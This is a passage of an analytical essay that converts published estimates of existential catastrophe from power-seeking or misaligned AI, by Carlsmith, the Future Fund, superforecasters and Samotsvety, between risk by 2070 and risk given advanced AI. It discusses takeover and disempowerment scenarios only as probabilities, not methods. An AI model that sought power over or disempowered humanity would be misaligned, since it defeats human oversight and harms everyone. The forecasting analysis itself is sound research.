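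### How much time the deadline leaves

The 2070 deadline applies to all six premises. If APS systems become feasible in 2068, the failures, the loss of control and the catastrophe must all follow within two years to count. The 7.9% is therefore the risk of catastrophe by 2070 given feasibility by 2070, and the eventual risk from those systems is at least as high.

Carlsmith's reasoning suggests that he may not have subtracted much for catastrophes that would come after 2070. He doubted that high-impact failures would happen because earlier, smaller accidents would serve as warnings, the systems might have limited capabilities or short-term goals, and everyone involved would have good reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale. He doubted that disempowerment would follow mainly because the world might respond in time to contain the damage. He did not mention that the catastrophe might come after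 2070. If he was judging whether it would ever happen, the 7.9% is closer to an eventual risk than the wording implies, and the 5% is somewhat too high as an estimate for 2070.

His remark that a later date would raise his numbers doesn't settle the matter, since the timelines premise alone could account for it.

Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts to replace his 65% with their own number, but the deadline complicates this too. A person who expects APS systems by 2030 might enter 95% and get 7.5%. But the other five credences are averages over all the arrival years Carlsmith thought possible, including late ones. An arrival in 2030 leaves forty years for a catastrophe to happen and less time beforehand for alignment research. Both are reasons to raise the other credences. The same problem affects a reader who thinks today's systems already qualify as APS and so enters 100%, which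 gives 7.9%.

### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* raising his estimate for 2070 to more than 10%. He said his probabilities had shifted but did not publish new credences for the premises, so the conversion can only be partial.

If Carlsmith's probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 is still 65%, his new estimate implies a risk of more than 15% given feasibility. If that probability has risen to 85%, the implied risk is more than 11.8%, and if it has risen to 100%, more than 10%. Only the last of these is a safe lower bound on the conditional risk, because the 65% comes from his 2021 view and the overall estimate of more than 10% from his 2022 view.

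The revision also shows that he had changed his mind about more than the timelines premise. Raising that premise to 100% lifts the product only to 7.9%, and adding his extra one or two points still leaves it just short of 10%. He must also have raised at least one of the later credences or given more weight to catastrophes outside the premises. Shorter timelines could still explain part of that change, since an earlier arrival leaves more time before 2070 for the later premises to come true.

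Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that he had moved somewhat, though not heavily, toward the much lower probabilities that a group of superforecasters had given for the same argument. He gave no new estimate.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and published a dozen of the reviews with their probabilities. Their estimates of the total risk of catastrophe by 2070 run from 0.00002%, from David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI. Soares's estimate is millions of times higher than Thorstad's, yet they give similar probabilities that advanced AI will arrive by 2070, with Thorstad at 75% and Soares at 85%.

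Because each total is a product, the ratio between two people's totals equals the ratio of their timelines credences multiplied by the ratio for everything else. The table applies this to four reviewers. The last column replaces each person's timelines credence with Carlsmith's 65% and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | Timelines | Product for 2070 | Risk by 2070 given feasibility | Product with timelines at 65% |
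|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| David Wallace (disempowerment only) | 10% | 1.7% | 17% | 11% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 77% | 90% | 59% |

Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, estimated a total probability about ten times lower than Carlsmith's. His longer timelines account for a factor of 2.6 and his other credences for a factor of 3.8. He thought that people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless progress was extremely fast, and that the values of any uncorrected systems would probably be only slightly wrong. These views concern the danger of APS systems, so they would still apply if the systems arrived tomorrow.

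The philosopher David Wallace also had a lower total than Carlsmith, but for the opposite reason. He gave no probability for the catastrophe premise, so the two can be compared only up to disempowerment, where his product is 1.7% and Carlsmith's is 5.4%. Timelines alone would make Wallace's figure 6.5 times lower than Carlsmith's. Given feasibility, however, he put the risk of disempowerment by 2070 at 17%, about twice Carlsmith's 8.3%. Wallace thought it less likely that misaligned APS systems would be easier to build than aligned ones, but much more likely that they would do enormous damage and take control if people deployed them. His total was lower mainly because he thought advanced AI was further away, so comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that he was less worried about it than Carlsmith.

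Lifland, a forecaster, gave the same 65% for timelines as Carlsmith, so the whole sixfold difference comes from the other premises. The other premises also account for most of the difference between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* responds to a shorter version of the argument, from the report's appendix, which has three premises: timelines, alignment difficulty, and disempowerment on the scale of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's credences were 65%, 35% and 20%, and Soares's were 85%, 95% and 95%. Soares's product is 17 times as large, with a factor of 1.3 from timelines and 13 from the other two premises.

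Soares added that most of his hope of survival came from having more time than he expected. This is consistent with his numbers, since worlds where APS systems are still not feasible in 2070 make up 15 percentage points of the 23% chance that the three premises don't all come true. Carlsmith asked how the odds would change if AGI came after 2070, and Soares said they would be much better. His 90% therefore applies only to arrivals before 2070, and using it for AGI in general would overstate his pessimism about late arrivals. Treating the 15 points as safe would ignore whatever risk he saw after 2070.

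Soares also thought his own 77% was too low, partly because of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. When people estimate a long chain of premises, they may hesitate to give any of them a very high probability and may not fully imagine the earlier ones being true, so the product comes out too small. Dividing by the probability of the timelines premise doesn't correct this, because the result is still the product of the other credences. Carlsmith checked his own estimate with the three-premise version, which gave him 4.6% in total and 7% given feasibility, close to his original answers. He put little weight on the agreement because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the longer argument.

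Daniel Kokotajlo's review shows how much this can matter. His six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate for 2070 was 65%. Dividing each by his 77% credence in the timelines premise gives conditional risks of 57% and 84%, respectively. He shared the worry about multiplying stages, which could explain the difference, as could catastrophes that the premises don't cover.

### Getting to 2070 and being safe

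Lifland's main objection was to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith's argument is about avoiding a catastrophe, but Lifland thought it should be about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely and humanity is fulfilling its potential. He compared this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions they are confident of winning from. A winning position for humanity might be one where the major developers have agreed to slow down, safer AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and researchers have made great progress on alignment.

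He expected Carlsmith's framing to push estimates down because it leads people to ask whether a particular set of systems will disempower humanity, when the harder requirement is that no developer anywhere deploys a system that would. With many developers, safety may be so difficult that very high probabilities of catastrophe are reasonable, but people are reluctant to give them.

The objection also means that a figure cut off at 2070 can understate the eventual risk. Carlsmith's 2021 credences leave a 35% chance that APS systems are not yet feasible by then and a chance of about 60% that they are feasible but have caused no catastrophe of the kind he described. That 60% includes worlds with lasting protection against misaligned AI and worlds that have been lucky so far. If a tenth of it later ended in catastrophe, the eventual risk given feasibility by 2070 would be 17%, more than double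 the 7.9%, without any change to his estimate for 2070.

Carlsmith replied that the probability of reaching a nearly ideal future was too broad a subject, because it would require estimates of human misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes without any obvious disaster, and existential risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity, and that he could have stressed this more. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the project, but answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

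Carlsmith's point about scope is a good reason not to estimate the chance of an ideal future, but an analyst converting his estimate still has to answer Lifland's narrower question. To turn the 7.9% into an eventual risk, the analyst has to know what fraction of the worlds that reach 2070 with APS systems and without a catastrophe are still in danger, and Carlsmith's six credences don't include it.

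## The Future Fund's 15% given AGI: turning it into a figure for 2070

Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070, so readers have to divide it by his probability of advanced AI by then to get the risk given advanced AI. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published a 15% estimate that assumed AGI. Converting it to a figure for 2070 means multiplying it by the probability of AGI by 2070, which the Fund did not give.

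The Fund published the estimate in its announcement of a prize competition, which offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed the Fund's mind. It said better answers about AI could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars of its grants. Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the Fund, presented the probabilities as his own betting odds, not necessarily those of his colleagues or funders.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Lower prize threshold | Upper prize threshold |
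|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential through loss of control of AGI, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

An entrant who moved one of these probabilities to a threshold could win $500,000. The $1.5 million prize was for moving either the conditional risk or the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75%. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the competition closed, the Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying entrants were very unlikely to be paid.

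Beckstead defined AGI by its effects. He asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI has arrived once AI systems transform the world as profoundly as that would, even if people still do a few of the jobs. AI that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential also counts as AGI, whatever happens to economic growth. On this definition, an AI catastrophe cannot happen without AGI arriving, so N(T) is zero.

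Beckstead's 15% covers only loss of control to the AI systems themselves. It leaves out the other danger the Fund named, a concentration of power among the people who have advanced AI.

### The same question at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) called it the "spiritual successor" to the Fund's. Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043 or about the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system, given AGI by 2070. The deadline in the second question, as in Beckstead's version, applies only to the arrival of AGI and not to the catastrophe.

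The judges, an anonymous panel of employees, ranged from about 10% to 45% on AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% on catastrophe given AGI by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). These ranges don't convert into a range of calendar estimates, because Open Philanthropy did not publish which answers came from the same judge. Suppose the risk given AGI by 2070 also applies to AGI by 2043. If the judge who gave 10% for AGI also gave 5% for catastrophe, and the judge who gave 45% also gave 50%, their products are 0.5% and 22.5%. If the pairing is reversed, the products are 5% and about 2.3%, which are much closer together even though the two judges still disagree widely on both questions.

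The judges also had some freedom in how they interpreted the AGI condition. Open Philanthropy described AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. It called the concept "notoriously thorny" and also welcomed essays about transformative or human-level AI.

The contest drew 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. In the discussion of the results, he wrote that the winning entries had not collectively changed the judges' views very much. He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest sought the best challenges to the judges' opinions.

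### A straight line from 2043 to 2100

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute converted Beckstead's 15% so that they could list it beside Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates. They assumed that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100. That is 40 percentage points in 57 years, or about 0.7 points a year, and 2070 comes 27 years into the period:

**F(2070) = 20% + (27/57) × 40% = 38.95%**

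Multiplying by 15% gives 5.8%. All the inputs are Beckstead's own, and the only thing the converters added was the line.

They did the same calculation with the lower prize thresholds. A straight line from a 10% chance of AGI by 2043 to 30% by 2100 reaches 19.47% in 2070, and multiplying that by the 7% conditional risk gives 1.4%. This figure uses the lower threshold for all three questions, although an entrant needed to shift only one of the estimates to win. Lowering only the conditional risk gives 2.7%, and lowering only the two AGI probabilities gives 2.9%.

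The upper thresholds can't be converted this way because Beckstead set none for 2100, which leaves the line without an endpoint. His own 60% can't be used there, because someone persuaded that AGI has a 45% chance of arriving by 2043 would presumably also raise their probability for 2100. The thresholds still limit the probability of AGI by 2070 to between 45% and 100%. Multiplying that range by a conditional risk of 35% gives between 16% and 35%.

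### How much the shape of the curve matters

Curves other than a straight line also pass through Beckstead's two points, including one with a constant arrival hazard. The chance that AGI has not arrived is 80% in 2043 and 40% in 2100, so it halves in 57 years, which implies a hazard of about 1.2% a year. By 2070 that chance has fallen to 0.8 × 2^(−27/57), or 57.6%, leaving a 42.4% chance that AGI has arrived.

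Beckstead described a third shape himself. His probability density, the chance of arrival per year, was roughly a trapezoid from 2022 to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail after that. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving over the next few decades but was less sure about later ones. The tail allowed for technological stagnation, a problem too hard for the available data, hardware and researchers, and obstacles he had not thought of. A trapezoid with 60% of the probability before 2100 puts just under 20% before 2043, which agrees with his stated figure, and about 41% before 2070.

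| Arrivals between 2043 and 2100 | AGI by 2070 | Multiplied by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All after 2070 | 20% | 3.0% |
| Straight line | 38.95% | 5.8% |
| Beckstead's trapezoid | 41% | 6.2% |
| Constant arrival hazard | 42.4% | 6.4% |
| All before 2070 | 60% | 9.0% |

The results from the three plausible curves differ by little more than half a percentage point. The trapezoid is the best choice because it is Beckstead's own, and under it the published 5.8% is slightly low. The first and last rows are the limits for any curve. They are six points apart, which is 15% of the 40-point difference in arrival probability between the two dates. In general, interpolation is safest when the forecaster's two dates are close together or the probabilities for them differ little.

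The result depends far more on the conditional risk than on the curve. With the straight line, changing the conditional risk from 15% to the lower threshold of 7% gives 2.7%, and changing it to the upper threshold of 35% gives 13.6%.

Estimates for dates before 2043 are less certain because Beckstead gave no probability for an earlier year. The probability of AGI by 2030 could be anything from zero to 20%. The trapezoid gives 7%, which multiplied by 15% is about 1%, but a forecaster who expected AGI around 2040 would have a much lower figure for 2030 with the same 20% for 2043. A report by Tom Davidson, one of Beckstead's sources, put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%. In a passage from his review of that report, which a commenter quoted under the prize announcement, the economist Robin Hanson warned that a model with the wrong shape probably makes its worst errors in the lowest percentiles.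 He was more comfortable using such simple models to estimate medians.

### The catastrophe has no deadline

Hadshar lists the result as "Future Fund, 2070, 5.8%", in a column with Carlsmith's 5% for the same year. Carlsmith's deadline applies to the catastrophe, but in Beckstead's question 2070 is only the deadline for AGI, and the extinction or loss of potential can come at any later time. The 5.8% is therefore the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and catastrophe eventually follows. The probability of catastrophe by 2070 can only be lower. If catastrophe always came ten years after AGI, only AGI that arrived by 2060 would count, and the straight line would give 4.8%. Beckstead did not say how long he expected the catastrophe to take, so the correction can't be calculated from his announcement.

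Beckstead and Carlsmith also disagree more than their calendar figures of 5.8% and 5.1% suggest. Beckstead's risk given arrival is almost double the 7.9% implied by Carlsmith's 2021 numbers. The calendar figures are close because Beckstead gives a 39% chance of arrival by 2070, against Carlsmith's 65%. Beckstead wrote that he found Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable", though the bottom line was perhaps somewhat low. Part of the gap may come from the milestones, since Carlsmith's timeline is for when APS systems become feasible, while Beckstead's is for AI that has already transformed the world.

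The 15% assumes AGI by 2070, so extending the figure to 2100 requires a separate estimate of the risk from AGI that arrives later. Beckstead gave a 60% probability of AGI by 2100, and on the straight line about 21 of those 60 points fall after 2070. If the later arrivals carried a risk of 5%, the total would be 6.9%, and if they carried 25%, it would be 11.1%. Multiplying 60% by 15% gives 9%, which is right only if AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 is as dangerous, on average, as AGI that arrives before 2070.

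### Replacing the timeline with a forecast from 2026

Beckstead's timeline is four years old, and many forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner. Keeping his 15% and replacing only the timeline shows how much the estimate for 2070 depends on when advanced AI arrives. The result combines two sources and should not be attributed to either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the survey panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

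The median of 2050 describes only the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, which have a probability of 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, and 15% of that gives a risk of 6%. Reading the median as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 would wrongly give 7.5%. The quartiles need the same correction, so the probability that AGI has arrived is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. It reaches 50% around 2057. The figures below for years that the survey did not cover are linear interpolations between these points.

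| AGI by | Beckstead, 2022 | Multiplied by 15% | Expert panel, 2026 | Multiplied by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 20% | 3.0% | 27% | 4.1% |
| 2050 | 25% | 3.7% | 40% | 6.0% |
| 2070 | 39% | 5.8% | 63% | 9.4% |
| 2100 | 60% | 9.0% | 80% | 12.0% |

The newer timeline raises the figure for 2070 by more than half. Interpolation again adds little error, because the panel's probability of AGI by 2070 must lie between 60% and 80%, which keeps the product between 9% and 12%. The panel's probability is also approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. If the experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century also give later dates for its arrival if it does come, multiplying the medians may not give the median expert's probability for a given year.

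There is some justification for keeping the 15% fixed. If early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, a timeline with a larger share of its arrivals in the early years should have a higher average risk. The panel gives more probability to AGI before 2070 than Beckstead's straight line does, but a smaller share of that probability falls before 2043 (43% versus 51%).

The definitions fit less well. The institute's AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This milestone is easier to reach than Beckstead's in that it excludes physical work and sets a generous cost limit. Such a system could also exist for years before it transformed the economy. But the milestone is harder to reach in other ways,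 because Beckstead allowed different programs for different jobs and did not require every one to outperform a 90th-percentile professional.

The two milestones would also differ if AI destroyed humanity before the panel had agreed on anything. Beckstead would count AGI as having arrived, but the institute's event could no longer happen. It isn't clear which milestone is harder to reach, so using one forecast for the other could give a probability that is too high or too low.

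The panel may also underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. These were short-range forecasts of capabilities, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts for a date such as 2050.

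### Earlier dates and the conditions attached to them

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 in August 2025, with a quarter of the probability before late November 2027 and a quarter after December 2041. In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions gave a median of October 2032. Forecasters can assign probability to dates after 2199, and had put only 1.4% there, so the median is not conditional on AGI arriving within the century. It can therefore be used directly, by multiplying a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 with a 15% risk given AGI to get 7.5%.

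The obstacle here is that Beckstead's 15% and the Metaculus question use different milestones. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, reproduces its criteria. They require a single system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send it text, images and audio. A system could do that without replacing most workers or changing the economy much. Beckstead's 15% is for AI that has had such effects, so it is probably too high for the Metaculus milestone, and the 7.5% is probably too high as a result.

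The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, has published still earlier dates. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

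The automation of white-collar work is closer to Beckstead's AGI than an automated AI researcher is, though it leaves out physical jobs and does not require companies to have actually automated the work. Multiplying 35% to 65% by 15% gives a risk of roughly 5% to 10% from AI that arrives before 2028. Beckstead's trapezoid gives only about a 5% chance of AGI by then, so the same multiplication gives 0.8%.

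The prediction for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the same condition presumably applies to the white-collar milestone. A calendar estimate also has to include futures with a slowdown. A 30% chance of a slowdown that kept such AI from arriving before 2028 would lower the range from 35%–65% to about 25%–46%. The condition matters more because Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A reader who thinks they might succeed would need to adjust their dates.

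These forecasts can also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The main cause was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

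Other observers agreed with the direction of the change but not its full extent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and noted that a pause or other collective action would make timelines longer.

Dates this early also make it much harder to justify keeping the 15% unchanged. Like Carlsmith's later credences, it was an average over early and late arrivals, here across the 48 years to 2070. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. Someone who adopts their timeline for their reasons would probably also put the risk given AGI's arrival well above 15%.

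## Two forecasting groups that answered in both forms

Beckstead never gave a probability of catastrophe by 2070, so nobody can check the converted 5.8% against his own answer. Superforecasters working for the company Good Judgment gave both calendar and conditional estimates, as did Samotsvety, a small team whose members had done well in public forecasting contests. Multiplying a group's conditional risk by its own probability of AGI avoids borrowing someone else's timeline, so any mismatch with the group's calendar estimate must come from the wording of the questions, the way the group combined its answers, or forecasts that contradict each other.

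### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a later series of surveys, says that some superforecasters qualify through high accuracy on Good Judgment's public forecasting site. It cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate on geopolitical questions for several years. That record is weaker evidence of their accuracy about 2070, and Carlsmith was unsure how far to defer to them on a deadline that distant.

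Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with AI expertise, answered the questions alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where these forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added their own. The final round was in May 2023. The figures below are the medians of everyone's last forecast.

| Question | Median |
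|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2070 through all six of Carlsmith's premises | 1% |
| AGI by 2043 | 12% |
| AGI by 2070 | 40% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% |
| Extinction or drastic loss of potential by 2200 through loss of control of AGI, given AGI by 2070 | 6% |

The last question adds a deadline for the catastrophe to Beckstead's question. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI exists by 2070 and a catastrophe follows by 2200. The same group's calendar estimate for 2070 was 1%.

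The three AGI forecasts can also be used to test the interpolation that Hadshar applied to the Future Fund's numbers. A straight line from 12% in 2043 to 60% in 2100 gives 34.7% for 2070, about five points below the superforecasters' answer. A constant arrival hazard gives 39.4%, almost exactly their answer. Multiplying these estimates by 6% gives 2.1% and 2.4%, so using the straight line would have changed the result by only 0.3 percentage points, much less than the gap between 2.4% and 1%.

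### Why the calendar estimate is lower

The 6% covers a period 130 years longer than the 1% does. The extra years matter a great deal because the superforecasters expected AGI late. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, and 28 of those 40 percentage points fall after 2043, which would leave less than three decades for a catastrophe before Carlsmith's deadline.

The extra time could explain the entire gap if the catastrophe came 22 or 23 years after AGI. This estimate assumes that the lag is always the same and that the 6% applies to every arrival year up to 2070. A 1% risk by 2070 then requires a 16.7% chance that AGI arrives early enough for the catastrophe to happen by that year. On a straight line between the forecasts for 2043 and 2070, the probability of AGI reaches 16.7% in about 2047. A lag of 22 or 23 years is plausible, since the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study,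 most of them superforecasters, thought that AI would need centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future.

But the two questions also describe different outcomes. The superforecasters gave 40% to Carlsmith's last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while he gave it 95%. He saw less reason to defer to forecasters on this premise because he regarded it as largely a question of philosophy and ethics. In the AGI question, the superforecasters had to judge whether humanity's potential had been "drastically curtailed", and some may have thought that any permanent loss of power to AI would qualify. If they all thought so, removing the last premise would raise the 1% to about 2.5%, again enough to close the gap. This estimate is rough because it divides one median by another. Either the lag or the broader outcome could explain the whole gap, so each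 probably explains only part of it.

The difference in milestones has the opposite effect, and on its own it should have made the calendar estimate the higher of the two. The superforecasters put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at 80%, twice their figure for AGI. These answers are compatible because the thresholds are defined differently, though Carlsmith questioned whether the definitions justify so wide a gap. A catastrophe caused by an APS system that falls short of AGI counts toward the 1% estimate but not the 2.4% estimate, unless a forecaster followed Beckstead in classifying any AI that destroys humanity's potential as AGI.

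The choice of milestone matters more when converting the 1% into a conditional risk. Dividing by 80% gives 1.25% given feasible APS systems. Dividing by 40% gives 2.5% given AGI, if all the catastrophes in the 1% involve AGI. The group's direct answer for risk given AGI was 6%, which is almost five times the first figure but only 2.4 times the second, so using the wrong milestone doubles the apparent inconsistency.

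### Why medians do not multiply

Each figure in these calculations is a separate median. Multiplying medians can give a result far from the one obtained by multiplying each forecaster's own figures and then taking the median, as with Carlsmith's six premises.

| Median answers | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
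| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall estimate | 0.3% | 1% |

Multiplying the medians gives three times the median overall estimate in the first round and one fifth of it in the last. The May medians would also be inconsistent if one person held them all. The first five multiply to a 0.5% chance that humanity is disempowered, but the overall estimate is a 1% chance that humanity is disempowered and that this is an existential catastrophe.

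Three people's answers from the public spreadsheet of the first round show how this happens.

| | AI expert 5 | AI expert 6 | Non-expert 9 | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 9% | 90% | 70% |
| Incentives | 30% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| High-impact failures | 80% | 2% | 15% | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 12% | 50% | 1% | 12% |
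| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Product | 0.16% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.45% |

All three think a catastrophe very unlikely, but for different reasons. Expert 6 doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 or do enormous damage, non-expert 9 doubts that they could disempower humanity, and expert 5 is the most sceptical about the incentives and about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. On most premises, the median is therefore higher than the strongest doubter's estimate. Combining the medians gives a risk of 0.45%, nearly three times the highest of the three individual risks.

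The error can also run the other way. Suppose three people assign probabilities to two premises, and their answers are 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%, but the median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. Multiplying medians reliably gives the median product only in special cases, such as when the forecasters rank in the same order on every premise, because the same person is then in the middle each time.

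Some superforecasters also gave an overall estimate that differed from the product of their own answers. AI expert 4's answers multiply to 0.007%, but that forecaster's overall estimate was 5%. For AI expert 9, the figures were 0.4% and 15%. Non-expert 6's overall estimate was 12%, slightly below the product of 16%. Good Judgment asked forecasters whether multiplying many premises had pushed their numbers too low, so some may have deliberately overridden the arithmetic. The spreadsheet has no individual answers from May 2023, so we can't tell how much of the final gap between 0.2% and 1% comes from such overrides and how much from the medians.

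The same doubt applies to the 2.4%, because 40% and 6% are medians and the individual answers to the AGI questions are also missing. With those answers, an analyst could multiply each person's two estimates and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) follows that order. Its survey asked for the risk by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the risk at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The institute calculated the share of the risk that each respondent attributed to AI, then took the median, which was about 67%. Dividing the two medians also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results.

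### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety published answers from eleven forecasters in September 2022. Lifland, one of the group's founders, collected them. Most members had read Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weeks. About five had some expertise in AI.

Lifland worried about in-group bias because many members belonged to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI as a major threat. He therefore calculated separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the forecasting group.

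| | All eleven | Subgroup of five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |

Lifland combined the answers to each question by removing the highest and the lowest, taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest, and converting the result back to a probability. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. If the remaining answers were 5%, 20% and 80%, their odds would be 0.053, 0.25 and 4. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.37, or a probability of 27%, between the median of 20% and the average of 35%.

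Trimming keeps one extreme answer from moving the group's figure very far, which is useful when answers run from 3% to 91.5%. It also leaves only three answers per question in the subgroup. Lifland's own estimate of takeover risk was 35%, and he could imagine moving to anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought and discussion.

Multiplying the conditional risk by the probability of AGI by 2100 gives 0.38 × 0.73, or 28%, compared with a direct answer of 25%. For the subgroup, 0.23 × 0.77 gives 18%, compared with 14%. The converted figures are higher than the direct answers by about a tenth and a quarter, but the two figures in each pair are much closer than the superforecasters' 2.4% and 1%.

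The 38% should be somewhat higher because it covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, while the 25% covers only takeover by misaligned AI. Lifland gave most of the weight in his own answer to takeover, but he considered the other AI catastrophes a significant part of it. The conditional question also sets no deadline for the catastrophe, while the 25% counts only a takeover by 2100.

The product also applies the 38% to AGI that arrives after 2070, which the question didn't cover. A straight line from 32% in 2042 to 73% in 2100 gives a 52% chance of AGI by 2070, and 38% of that is 20%. That leaves a 21% chance that AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100, and the total would match the group's direct answer if the risk from those later arrivals were only 25%. For the subgroup, that risk would have to be about 9%. These figures attribute the whole mismatch to the arrival date, so they exaggerate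 any difference in risk the forecasters saw between early and late AGI.

Samotsvety's method of aggregation can create a gap even without trimming. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance and the risk given AGI 10%, while another gives 80% and 90%. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives 5% and 72%, which combine to 27% by the geometric mean of odds. Combining the answers to each question first gives 67% for AGI and 50% for the risk, for a product of 33%. The two results would match exactly under geometric means of probabilities, but under geometric means of odds they match only approximately, and the error grows when the probabilities are large. Trimming adds to the problem because it can remove different people from different questions.

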